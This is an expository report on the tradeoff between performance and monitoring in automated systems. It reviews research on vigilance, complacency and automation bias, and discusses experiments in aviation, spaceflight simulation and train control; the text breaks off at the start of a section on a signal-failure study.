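# The tradeoff between performance and monitoring in highly automated systems

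## The tradeoff and the terms needed to discuss it

Designers of automated systems that keep a person in charge face a tradeoff between performance and monitoring. When a machine takes over more of a task, the person and machine together usually do it better, and the person works less hard. But the person may watch the process less closely and cope worse when the machine fails. Most of the early cases came from aviation. The same problem arises in power stations, chemical plants, train cabs and anywhere else a person must supervise a quantity that a machine holds steady.

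Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, retold an incident from a cockpit newsletter. An airliner was levelling off under its altitude preselect, a device that stops a climb or descent at a height the crew has chosen. The throttles were at idle, and the speed dropped almost to the stall, where the wing no longer produces enough lift, before the crew noticed and added power. Wiener and Curry could not tell whether the equipment had failed, the crew had set it up wrongly, or the pilots were counting on an automatic throttle that was not engaged. Whatever the cause, the falling speed would have shown on the airspeed indicator, which a pilot flying by hand would have had to look at. The airspeed indicator is one of the primary instruments, the displays that show the state of the process itself (speed, altitude, pressure) rather than the automation's own messages.

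In this tradeoff, automation improves routine performance, which is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works correctly. Few people dispute this benefit, since there would be little reason to install a system that neither did the job better nor reduced the workload. The drawback appears when the automation fails. One direct measure of it is return-to-manual performance, which is how well the person does the task alone after the automation has stopped. Researchers call these two claims together the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall. There is still disagreement about how general the effect is.

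Attention is supposed to connect the two halves of the tradeoff. Automation lowers workload, the mental effort that a task demands, and so frees attention. Often this is the purpose of automating, because the operator can then plan ahead or handle a second job. But the operator may not use the freed attention for anything useful. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew an approach and reported their thoughts at set moments. At higher levels of automation, when they had no interaction with the system, the pilots thought more often about unrelated things instead of planning the rest of the flight.

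One weakness of this account is that automation does not always lower workload. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Passive watching can also be tiring. So anyone testing for the tradeoff has to measure workload and attention separately, rather than infer attention from workload.

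### Where the problem came from

The research began when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out whether lookouts at radar screens got worse over the course of a watch. His subjects did nothing but watch a clock-like display, whose pointer moved in regular steps, and report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour and more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the 75 years of research that followed, adds that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on results could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

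By 1980, the discussion of monitoring had turned to pilots. Cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate most flight-deck functions, and Wiener and Curry argued that the question was now whether a given function should be automated. They credited the ground proximity warning system, mandatory in the United States from 1974, with a sharp fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain, despite its frequent false alarms. But they suspected that cockpit automation might already have passed the optimal level, and they cited accidents as evidence.

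The best-known case is the loss of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972. A landing-gear light had failed to come on, and air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, flying on autopilot, while the crew investigated. The captain and first officer took the lamp fitting apart and had trouble reassembling it, and nobody in the cockpit noticed that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was descending in a slow spiral. An altitude chime sounded in the cockpit, and a radar controller who saw the descent made an ambiguous inquiry, but the crew never detected the loss of height and flew into the ground. In another case, a Boeing 707 cruising over the Atlantic at 36,000 feet lost 30,000 feet after its autopilot disengaged so gently that the crew did not react until the aircraft was in a steep spiral.

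Wiener and Curry drew on such cases to distinguish two kinds of automation. A designer can automate control, so that the person monitors the machine, or automate monitoring, so that the machine monitors the person and the process and raises an alarm. The two are independent, so a cockpit can have a lot of one and little of the other. Adding an alarm may not be enough when a pilot has stopped watching. The alarm on the Eastern aircraft sounded but did not prevent the crash. The number of alarms also grew, from 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 to 455 on the later 747.

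Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, turned these worries into a general argument. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks always include checking that the automatic system is working and taking over (or calling someone who can) when it is not.

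Neither duty suits a person who has been sitting idle. On checking, Bainbridge cited Mackworth's finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm must therefore do the basic monitoring, but then it is unclear who will notice when the alarm breaks. Checking is also difficult when the computer makes complex decisions. The plant installed it because it can decide faster than a person and take more variables into account, so the person cannot verify its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

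Taking over is no easier. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and set the process swinging. Operators also carry a running picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build: Bainbridge notes that people on manual plants would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. Someone who must act within a minute of an alarm has no such picture. And the failure may arrive late and large, because an automatic controller keeps correcting against a developing fault, and the trend stays invisible until the fault is beyond control. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on operator training. (One form of it is failure training, in which instructors make the automation fail on purpose.)

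Her paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Her half-hour limit is a stronger claim than the laboratory data support. In three classic curves reproduced in *The vigilance decrement*, subjects detected between roughly 67 and 85 percent of signals at the start, and between just over 50 and about 75 percent after 80 to 120 minutes. That loss would be serious in a safety-critical job, but the subjects still detected more than half the signals. However, they saw about 30 signals an hour. Detection tends to fall as signals become rarer, and a good autopilot may go years without a fault, so the real task could well be harder than the laboratory one. Her points about lost skill and the missing picture would hold even for an operator who watched perfectly, so poor performance after a failure does not by itself prove poor monitoring.

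### Stages, levels and degrees

So far this report has used "more automation" loosely. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave the phrase a structure that most later work uses. They divided a task into four stages that a machine can perform: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

In a hospital, for example, a monitor that sounds an alert when a patient's readings turn abnormal automates the gathering of information, since it directs the doctor's attention to those readings. Software that combines the symptoms into a diagnosis automates analysis. If it also recommends a treatment, it automates the choice of action, and an infusion pump that delivers the drug automates carrying out that action.

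Each stage has levels of automation, which describe how much of the stage the machine does and how much it leaves to the person. When a treatment is being chosen, for example, software at a low level lists several options and the doctor picks one. At a higher level, the software selects one treatment and proceeds unless the doctor vetoes it. At the highest level, it decides alone. Levels at different stages are largely independent, so a hospital can combine fully automatic diagnosis with a treatment that the doctor chooses unaided, or the reverse.

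To study whether more automation makes people worse at handling failures, researchers need a way to compare how automated two systems are. They usually rank systems by degree of automation. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree of automation if its level of automation is higher or if it automates a later stage. It follows that combining higher levels with more automated stages also counts as more automation.

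A system that automates a later stage normally automates the earlier ones too, and in that case the rules reduce to comparing systems stage by stage. Each system gets four numbers, one per stage, with 0 for manual, 1 for a low level of automation and 2 for a high one. System B has the higher degree of automation if none of its numbers is lower than system A's number for the same stage and at least one is higher.

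| System A | System B | Higher degree |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts; lists treatments (2, 2, 1, 0) | Alerts; selects one treatment (2, 2, 2, 0) | B, by level |
| Alerts only (2, 0, 0, 0) | Alerts and diagnoses (2, 2, 0, 0) | B, by stage |
| Alerts; suggests diagnoses (2, 1, 0, 0) | Alerts; diagnoses; selects and gives the drug (2, 2, 2, 2) | B, by both |
| Alerts; makes the full diagnosis (2, 2, 0, 0) | Alerts; leaves diagnosis to the doctor; lists treatments (2, 0, 1, 0) | No ranking |

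The scheme cannot rank the two systems in the last row, because system A does more at an earlier stage and system B does a little at a later one. The numbers show only order, so adding them up does not establish that A is more automated by four to three. Adding them would assume that a step up in diagnosis is equal to a step up in treatment, and there is no scale for checking that. A buyer choosing between the two cannot use the degree of automation to predict which will leave staff worse prepared for a failure, and would have to test them against each other.

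### Four ways in which a supervisor can fail

Accident reports and ordinary speech use words such as "inattention" and "over-reliance" for several different failings. Gouraud and colleagues, for example, cite an analysis by Mosier and colleagues of incident reports to NASA, which found a probable vigilance failure in 77 percent of the incidents where investigators suspected over-reliance on automation. We can tell from this figure that the problem is common, but not which failing is involved, and different failings need different remedies.

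Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare and unpredictable events over a long period. A decline shows when the same person, at the same display, misses more signals or answers them more slowly late in a watch than early on. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signals from noise, allows two explanations. In this theory, each event produces an impression whose strength is drawn from one distribution when there is a signal and from another when there is none. The observer reports a signal when the impression exceeds a criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions divided by their standard deviation. Detections can fall because d′ has shrunk or because the criterion has become stricter. A stricter criterion also reduces false reports.

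The first studies to apply the theory, both from 1963, contradicted each other. Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* gives weight to a third explanation, that the observer stops attending to the display for part of the time. An observer who looks away makes neither correct nor false reports, which is statistically hard to distinguish from a mixture of a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity. A test that records only the faults operators catch cannot distinguish among the three explanations.

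Complacency means checking an automated function less often than its possible failures warrant. It does not necessarily grow with time on watch. A complacent operator looks at the primary instruments less often than under manual control, and less often than the risk of a fault justifies. Looking less often at a machine that rarely fails may be reasonable, so a drop in checking is evidence of complacency only if checking falls below some standard of how much the task needs.

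A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, recounted by Gouraud and colleagues, helps separate complacency from fatigue. Volunteers in a simplified flight task caught over 70 percent of engine faults when they monitored for them by hand. When an imperfect automatic system handled the faults while the volunteers steered and managed fuel, their detection of its failures dropped substantially. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. If boredom had been the cause, detection would, if anything, have been worse in that condition. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded, from a wider set of studies, that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

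Automation bias is giving an automated recommendation more weight than the available evidence supports. Its clearest behavioral sign is a commission error, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation even though other instruments contradict it. A 1976 takeoff at Denver may be an example. The stall warning of a Texas International DC-9 went off at about 150 knots, while airspeed and pitch were normal. The crew believed the warning, abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway. Wiener and Curry thought that the pilots, with a split second to decide, probably had little choice but to treat the alarm as real. Whether the crew showed automation bias depends on how strongly the evidence at that moment supported the alarm, which cannot be determined from the outcome.

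The opposite mistake, an omission error, is failing to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. Writers have long classed both errors as automation bias. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues separated them, linking wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. This distinction is useful for designing tests because the two errors need different trials, one in which the automation gives a wrong recommendation and one in which it gives no alert while a fault develops.

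Loss of situation awareness is a gap in what the operator knows. The three levels of situation awareness are perceiving the system's present state, understanding what it means, and projecting what the system will do next. The direct way to find a gap is to interrupt the task and ask the operator what the speed is now, whether it is right for this stretch of track, and where it will be in a minute. An operator who has stopped checking will usually fail the first question. One who looks at the right instrument can still fail the second, and a record of eye movements would not reveal that failure. Bainbridge notes that plants used to make operators keep a written log of readings so that they would pay attention, but people could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

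## Testing one task at several degrees of automation

Comparing people who work by hand with people who use an automated aid can show whether the aid helps. To show its drawbacks as well, the experimenter has to let people get used to the aid, make it go wrong, and then take it away. To find out whether more automation increases both the benefits and the drawbacks, the experimenter has to run the same task at two or more degrees of automation.

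The experiment needs a manual control group, who work without the aid throughout, because people get better at a new task over a few hours. An improvement after participants receive the aid means little unless it is larger than the control group's. The control group should also face the fault that the aid will get wrong. If they misdiagnose it too, the fault was hard to diagnose, and the aided participants' mistakes are not evidence about the aid.

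The aid has to work correctly for a period before it fails, because an operator who has never seen it get anything right has no reason to rely on it. The wrong output should then come without warning. The primary instruments also have to show evidence that contradicts it, because following an output the operator could not have known was wrong would not be an error. People who have seen an aid fail tend to check it more carefully afterwards, so only the first wrong output shows how they monitored the aid before any failure. Each participant provides only one such observation, so these trials need many participants.

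The last part is a block of work without the automation. If its faults match those of a manual block at the start, the difference between the two blocks measures return-to-manual performance. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) ran an experiment with all of these parts and found both a gain and a loss.

### A simulated life-support system

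Fifty-six engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges until a fault, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, upsets the oxygen or nitrogen supply. A master alarm then comes on. The operator has to work out which of nine possible faults has occurred, choose the matching repair order from a menu, and hold the affected subsystem steady by hand during the 60-second repair. If the order is wrong, the alarm stays red and the operator has to continue manual control until the right repair is finished.

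The readings that identify a fault (tank levels, valve flows and history graphs) stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and then appear for 10 seconds. Real control rooms mostly do not work this way, but it lets the experimenter log every reading that each person opens. The students also had to write down the carbon dioxide value every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. These side tasks matter because, in the earlier studies of complacency, people neglected the automation mainly when they had something else to do.

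Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned the students to four groups of 14. The first group worked by hand throughout. The second had an aid that displayed a diagnosis with the alarm and left the rest to the operator. The third group's aid also listed the actions to take, which the operator still had to carry out. The fourth group's aid displayed both the diagnosis and the actions, then carried out all the actions once the operator confirmed. Each aid automates one more stage than the one before it, so the three can be ranked by degree of automation.

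Everyone spent a four-and-a-half-hour first session learning to diagnose and manage the faults by hand, and passed a test on the procedures. On the second day the aided groups practised with their aids, which were always right during practice. The experimenters still told these participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

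The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes, each with six faults of matching type and complexity. All four groups worked by hand in blocks 1 and 5, and three of them had their aids in blocks 2, 3 and 4. At the end of block 4, after 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis for an additional, seventh fault.

### The gains

In block 1, the four groups diagnosed between 81 and 87 percent of faults correctly. With the aids, accuracy rose to about 100 percent. The manual group reached 91 percent over the same three blocks, so practice explains only part of the improvement. The aided groups also identified faults faster than the manual group.

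The students rated their workload after each block on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that averages six ratings. Workload ratings fell in every group during blocks 2 to 4, including the manual one, but most in the group with automatic execution. That group also improved at the carbon dioxide log as soon as it got the aid. The groups with the two less automated aids improved more slowly, and the manual group hardly changed. Reaction times to the icon did not differ reliably between groups, so of the two side tasks, only the log showed a benefit from the freed attention.

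| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and advice | Automatic execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Mean time oxygen was out of range during faults | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Followed the one wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 7 of 14 (50%) | 5 of 14 (35.7%) |

The third aid's advantage in oxygen control is easy to explain, since only that aid did any of the controlling. The advantage was statistically significant against the diagnosis-only group and fell just short of significance against the other. The faster identification is more surprising, because all three aids displayed the same diagnosis at the same moment. People using the most automated aid were quicker to accept that diagnosis.

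Manzey and colleagues measured identification time from the alarm to the correct repair order, and checking time from the alarm to the first repair order. The two are the same when the first order is correct. Nearly every diagnosis was correct, so the eight seconds saved at the highest degree of automation were also eight seconds less checking. A buyer who treats them as purely a gain in speed is counting reduced checking as a benefit. Whether the shorter checks were also worse depends on what people did when the diagnosis was wrong.

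### The one wrong diagnosis

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. In the manual group, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly. If the aids had made no difference, an exact test on these counts gives about a 1 in 80 chance of a difference at least this large. The fault was therefore not especially hard to diagnose, and on this one occasion the aid misled students, most of whom would have identified the fault correctly without it.

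Lost skill is a poor explanation for the error, because in block 5, which came straight afterwards, the aided groups diagnosed faults by hand about as accurately as they had in block 1, and faster. They had also all heard the warning, so no one had led them to believe that the aid was infallible. The experiment had no unwarned group, so it did not measure how much the warning helped, but the warning clearly did not prevent the error.

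The three degrees of automation did not differ reliably in how often people made this error, and the highest degree had the lowest count. This counts only slightly against the lumberjack effect, because the groups were small. With 14 people in a group, 5 errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent, and 7 errors with one from about 23 to 77 percent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 35 and 50 percent, an experimenter would need about 170 people in each group, which would be a very large trial at nine hours per person. The result is therefore good evidence that having an aid of this kind produces such errors, but weak evidence that the degree of automation makes no difference to them.

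The study's design is another reason to expect similar rates. The failure was a wrong diagnosis, and all three groups received the same diagnosis and had the same displays to check it against. The aids differed only in what they did after the diagnosis. A trial with a correct diagnosis but a wrong recommended action would have put the third and fourth groups at risk, but not the second.

The share of participants who follow a wrong diagnosis also varies between experiments. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with a similar task and aid, in which the share was 21 percent in one and 75 percent in the other.

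#### Opening a display without taking it in

In those earlier experiments, most of the people who erred had not checked properly. In this one, according to the log, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every display they needed to see that it was wrong. The share of necessary displays opened did not differ reliably between the students who erred and those who caught the error.

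Students who caught the error spent longer on each display than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent the same time per display as on any ordinary fault. Manzey and colleagues take this as a sign of looking without seeing: the students who missed it kept doing the check the experimenters had asked for but had stopped processing what was on the screen.

The students may instead have noticed the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway, which would be automation bias. Manzey and colleagues thought this unlikely because the students were well trained, the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis, and people who notice a conflict would be expected to linger over it. They acknowledged that the data did not settle the question, and ran a second experiment in which they questioned people immediately after the error. Most of those who had opened everything could not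 correctly report what they had seen.

This is the experiment's most useful finding for anyone who has to verify that operators still monitor. A supervisor who judged operators' checking by counting the displays they opened would have passed 11 of the 18 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis. An operator can follow the procedure and open the displays without being likely to notice a problem.

Timing the displays is better, but only under the right conditions. While the aid was working correctly, the students who would later miss the error spent as long on each display as those who would later catch it. An auditor with perfect records of normal operation would have found nothing to tell them apart. The difference appeared only when there was an error to see, which means that the auditor has to put one there. It would also be a mistake to conclude that operators should keep each display open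 for some minimum number of seconds. The longer looks were probably a result of noticing the contradiction, and forcing people to look longer may not make them notice it. (Other measures, including eye tracking and questions asked during the task, have their own strengths and gaps.)

### Which checks people dropped

To set a standard for how much checking was enough, Manzey and colleagues used the structure of the task to determine which readings were useful for checking each diagnosis and which of those were strictly necessary to confirm it.

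Over blocks 2 to 4, the students opened fewer and fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 93.5 percent of the necessary ones, with no reliable decline. They had learned which readings they could do without, which saved effort and left the check just as conclusive. A monitoring programme would therefore have been wrong to treat the fall in their total checks as growing complacency.

The students did skip more of the necessary checks when checking took more work. They completed 97.6 percent of the checks for the simplest faults, which took two readings to confirm, and 93.1 percent for faults that took three or four readings. For the most complex faults, they completed 91.1 percent. The symptoms of these faults fitted two different diagnoses, so the operator had to open two readings and also intervene in the system twice to see how it responded.

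The degree of automation made a difference only on these complex faults. Students with automatic execution completed fewer of the steps than the other two aided groups. Most opened the necessary readings but tended to skip the interventions they needed to tell the two diagnoses apart. They were the only group that never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that the habit of leaving control to the machine had spread to the checking stage.

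The effect is small in absolute terms, but it suggests that designers should compare the effort of testing a recommendation with the effort of confirming it. If confirming takes one click and testing takes several minutes of manipulation, operators will be tempted to skip the test, especially when the machine handles everything afterwards. This is another effect that a count of displays would miss, because the students skipped an action.

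### After the aid was gone

The final manual block showed less loss of diagnostic skill than the theory would suggest. Even after two hours with a machine that supplied the diagnosis, the students identified faults faster in block 5 than in block 1, as one would expect after several hours of practice, and their share of correct diagnoses did not change reliably.

The only loss was in controlling the system by hand during a fault. From block 1 to block 5, the groups with the two lesser aids became considerably better at keeping oxygen within range, while the group with automatic execution became slightly worse. Practice would otherwise have improved that group's control too, as it did the others', so its loss was larger than the slight decline.

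The evidence for this is thin. The effect reached significance when Manzey and colleagues pooled the two lesser aids and compared them with the third, and they had lost the oxygen data of four people in those groups to technical problems. They call the indications weak. However, the loss occurred where one would predict, since the group with automatic execution had not practised stabilising the system, and that was the skill that failed to improve. They also cite an earlier experiment by Endsley and Kiris that had a similar result in a planning task. People took longer to decide once the decision aid was removed, and the group whose aid most resembled automatic execution showed the largest loss.

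The weak loss of manual performance and the larger rate of following wrong diagnoses were both measured over a few hours of work. In a real control room, skills fade and habits form over months and years, so Manzey and colleagues expected their experiment might understate the loss of manual performance. The rate of following wrong diagnoses is harder to extrapolate. A professional who has seen ten thousand correct outputs may check less than a student who has seen 18, but may also recognise a wrong one more easily.

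### Pilots in icing conditions

The degree of automation made no visible difference to errors in the spacecraft task, but it did in a cockpit. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested 27 pilots in three groups of nine. One group flew without an aid, one had a status display that showed where ice was on the aircraft, and one had a command display that recommended what to do about it. In the four-stage scheme, the status display automates analysis, and the command display also automates the choice of action.

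The study was part of a larger project to design an ice management system for aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the project in more detail. Commercial pilots each flew 20 instrument approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight, and not at all in four. The two kinds of ice require different responses, and the pilot cannot see the tailplane. The aid was right 70 percent of the time.

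Pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, about 18 percent with accurate information, and about 89 percent with inaccurate information. These figures combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder report that inaccurate information was particularly harmful with command displays and when the kind of icing was unfamiliar. Pilots followed the wrong advice even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it.

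A correct output from the aid lowered the chance of a stall by about 12 percentage points, and a wrong one raised it by about 59, so it took roughly five correct outputs to offset one wrong one. At 70 percent reliability, pilots would stall in about 39 percent of cases (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to break even. This assumes that pilots would treat a more reliable aid the same way, but they would probably follow it more readily and be less prepared for its errors.

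Two differences may explain why the degree of automation mattered here and not in the spacecraft. The first is time. A pilot close to a stall on approach has seconds to act and can carry out a recommended action at once, but a pilot told only that there is ice on the tail must still work out what to do. That extra step takes time when the report is right, but it gives the pilot a chance to notice when the report is wrong. The second difference is the source of the error. The command display could recommend a wrong action directly, while all three spacecraft aids shared the same wrong diagnosis.

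Accounts also differ on what the command group saw. Bragg and colleagues say one group received the location of the ice and the other received the appropriate response. Manzey and colleagues, in their summary, say the command display gave both. If the command pilots saw only the recommended response, they had less to compare with what they felt through the seat, and the extra harm may have come as much from missing information as from the higher degree of automation.

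Manzey and colleagues describe another experiment that supports this pattern. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman studied military command decisions and compared an aid that organised information with three levels of decision aid. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a single best choice.

The icing trial, however, tests only part of the tradeoff. It had a manual group, two degrees of automation and wrong outputs that the pilots could have detected, but it compared aided with unaided approaches and did not measure how the aided pilots would have flown after losing the aid for good. The aid was also wrong in 30 percent of cases, which gave pilots many chances to learn to distrust it. This makes the harm more striking, but it also means the trial provides little evidence of how people react to a first failure after a long run of success.

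### When more automation led to more checking

Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*, found something close to the opposite. They used an earlier version of the life-support simulation, with three degrees of automation. At the lowest, operators had a computerised guide to finding faults. At the middle, the system diagnosed the fault and advised on recovery. At the highest, it also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. In 10 percent of trials the support failed completely, and operators had to find the fault themselves.

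While the automation worked, it made diagnoses faster and more accurate and lowered workload, as usual. When it failed, the time people took to identify a fault unexpectedly increased more at the middle degree than at the highest. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that operators at the highest degree were in better practice when the support disappeared because they had not had to carry out the recovery themselves and had used the time to look at the system and assess the fault. Designers therefore need not always return to a lower degree of automation to keep people informed, they argued, provided that the interface makes the relevant readings easy to look up.

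This seriously challenges the idea that more automation always means less monitoring. But Manzey and colleagues, who found shorter checking times at the highest degree of automation in an experiment with almost the same task, point to two problems with the comparison.

The first is time pressure. In the earlier experiment, the system at the highest degree waited for a fixed interval before it acted so that the operator could object, and checking during that interval did not delay the repair. At the middle degree, the operator had to start the recovery, so checking delayed it. In the later experiment, the aid at the highest degree acted as soon as the operator confirmed, so checking before confirming delayed the action. The highest degree produced more checking in the earlier experiment, where the wait was compulsory, and less in the later one.

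The other problem is that performance improved strongly with practice during the earlier experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of a difference between conditions comes from the automation and how much from practice.

The failures also differed. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the support disappeared, so the operators had no wrong advice to resist. Someone may be well prepared to work without an aid and still accept a false diagnosis from it, so neither trial can replace the other.

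Comparing the two spacecraft experiments suggests that the length of the pause before the machine acts may influence checking as much as the degree of automation does, but neither experiment varied that pause on its own. A designer considering a veto period could test its effect by giving two groups the same highly automated aid and the same wrong diagnosis, letting one group start the repair at once and making the other wait.

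## Measuring attention to the primary instruments

In the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the software could log every check. A train cab shows all its gauges at once, and nothing records which ones the driver reads. Anyone assessing drivers' attention has to infer it from which faults they catch, how quickly they react, what they know when questioned, or where their eyes are pointing. These measures can give different results for the same driver.

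Two simulator experiments for the US Federal Railroad Administration show how much they can disagree. At high speed, a train driver has less time to read signals and needs more distance to stop. A machine that controls the speed could help, but it might also change what the driver attends to. Lanzilotta and Sheridan (2005), in *Human Factors Phase III*, and Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer (2005), in *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention*, each tested 12 people, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on versions of the same simulator. (The reports came out in 2005, but the work dates from the 1990s.)

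Everyone drove in three modes. Under manual control, the driver set the speed with a lever. With partial automation, the driver chose a speed and cruise control held it, but the driver still did most of the braking. With full automation, an autopilot changed the speed along the route and the driver supervised.

### Planting failures

The most direct test is to make an instrument show a fault and see whether the operator notices. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used this test in a 1993 flight-task experiment, in which the automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and changed during the session for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose automation had variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures well in either condition.

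A badly designed test can therefore pass operators who would miss the same fault at work. The assessor should keep the operator's other duties in the session, let the automation behave as steadily as it normally does, and wait well past 20 minutes before introducing the failure.

In the train simulator, Marinakos and colleagues introduced two kinds of equipment failure. In a motor failure, the current gauge for one of the four motors dropped to zero for 12 seconds. In a bearing failure, the temperature of a wheel bearing rose at almost twice its normal maximum rate for 20 seconds. The driver had to notice the change and press a reset key before the fault cleared itself, or it counted as a miss. Each round trip took 45 minutes and included about two of these failures.

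In *Effects of Control Automation on Operator Attention and Risk Probability* (Marinakos, 1997), the thesis behind the report, drivers caught 22 of 27 failures with full automation (81 percent), 21 of 28 under manual control (75 percent) and 18 of 28 with partial automation (64 percent). By these figures, drivers monitored equipment best with full automation and worst with partial automation, but the differences were not statistically significant. An experimenter would need about 100 failures in each mode, nearly four times as many, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between 81 and 64 percent.

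Adding failures to each trip would produce more data, but drivers would start looking for them. The assessor can instead test more people, or the same people over many ordinary shifts, but both take longer and cost more.

The assessor should also count false alarms. In the train experiment, when nothing was wrong, drivers pressed the reset key six times with full automation, three times with partial automation and twice under manual control. Some of the autopilot's advantage may therefore have come from drivers being more willing to report a fault, rather than better at seeing one. Marinakos and colleagues found no reliable difference in sensitivity between the modes and weak evidence of a difference in willingness to report.

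Marinakos and colleagues also attributed the decline over each trip to drivers becoming less willing to report a fault. Across the three modes, drivers caught 22 failures in the first 15 minutes, 20 in the second and 19 in the third, while false alarms went from five to six to none. The researchers' index of willingness to report changed sharply in the last 15 minutes, but it automatically takes its most extreme value when there are no false alarms, so the change reflects only about six fewer key presses. This is weak evidence for deciding whether drivers had become more cautious or had stopped looking.

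### Timing the response

Lanzilotta and Sheridan measured the time from the start of each failure to the correct response, because a count of detections would not distinguish a driver who reacts in two seconds from one who reacts in eleven. Their drivers worked three-hour sessions and faced motor failures, a slow loss of brake pressure, and cars stuck on a level crossing. The table gives the mean response time, with the standard deviation in brackets.

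| Failure | Manual | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pressure | 22.8 s (16.3) | 32.7 s (30.4) | 22.0 s (16.4) |
| Motor | 11.4 s (15.1) | 20.1 s (29.5) | 12.7 s (10.6) |
| Car on the crossing | 4.1 s (4.2) | 4.1 s (3.5) | 5.1 s (4.4) |

Response times to both kinds of equipment failure varied far more with partial automation than in the other two modes, and the difference was statistically significant. The test for this difference is sensitive to a few extreme values, and some drivers did respond extremely late. One took 119 seconds to deal with a brake failure, long enough for the train to cover more than three miles at the trip's average speed. Rare long delays matter more for safety than the average, so an assessor should report the slowest responses as well as the mean.

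This result fits the detection counts better than it first appears to. In the earlier experiment, a failure lasted until the driver dealt with it. In the later one, Marinakos set time limits close to the earlier average response times, so a very late response would have counted as a miss. Drivers did worst at equipment failures under partial automation by both measures, and there was little difference between manual control and full automation.

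#### Reaction time and stopping distance

The two experiments seem to contradict each other on the stuck cars. Lanzilotta and Sheridan found no reliable difference in how soon drivers braked. Marinakos and colleagues measured how far short of the car the train stopped, and found that drivers stopped farthest away under manual control and closest with full automation. One driver stopped 311 feet short under manual control, 14 feet short with full automation, and 12 feet short with partial automation. But another stopped farther away with partial automation (293 feet) than under manual control (261 feet).

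Both findings could be right. In the timing experiment, drivers with full automation took a second longer on average, but 24 responses in each mode were too few to establish a difference that small. Even so, a train travels about 91 feet in a second at 62 miles an hour, the speed limit for crossings in the later experiment. Stopping distance also depends on how hard the driver brakes, which reaction time does not measure.

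The differences in stopping distance are statistically significant at the usual threshold only if one assumes beforehand that automation could not have helped. But the comparison leaves out two drivers who hit the car, one with partial and one with full automation, and including them would have made automation look worse.

A driver who was watching well may also stop late. Marinakos and colleagues suggest that drivers with full automation saw the car as early as anyone else, but then had to find out how fast they were going before deciding how hard to brake. This does not explain the results with partial automation, since those drivers knew their speed best and still stopped closer to the car than under manual control. One participant gave another possible reason for stopping late. After setting the speed, he or she let go of the controls to check other information, and then had to grab them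 again when a car appeared.

#### A signal failure under four levels of automation

Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2012), in *Level of automation*, also used distance to measure attention. Forty students drove a simulated passenger train with one of four levels of automation. One group drove by hand, a second had signals displayed in the cab, a third had those signals and a system that intervened if the train went too fast, and a fourth had an autopilot. A trackside signal failed either within the first 10 minutes or after 60 minutes, and the experimenters recorded how far the train was from the signal when emergency braking began.

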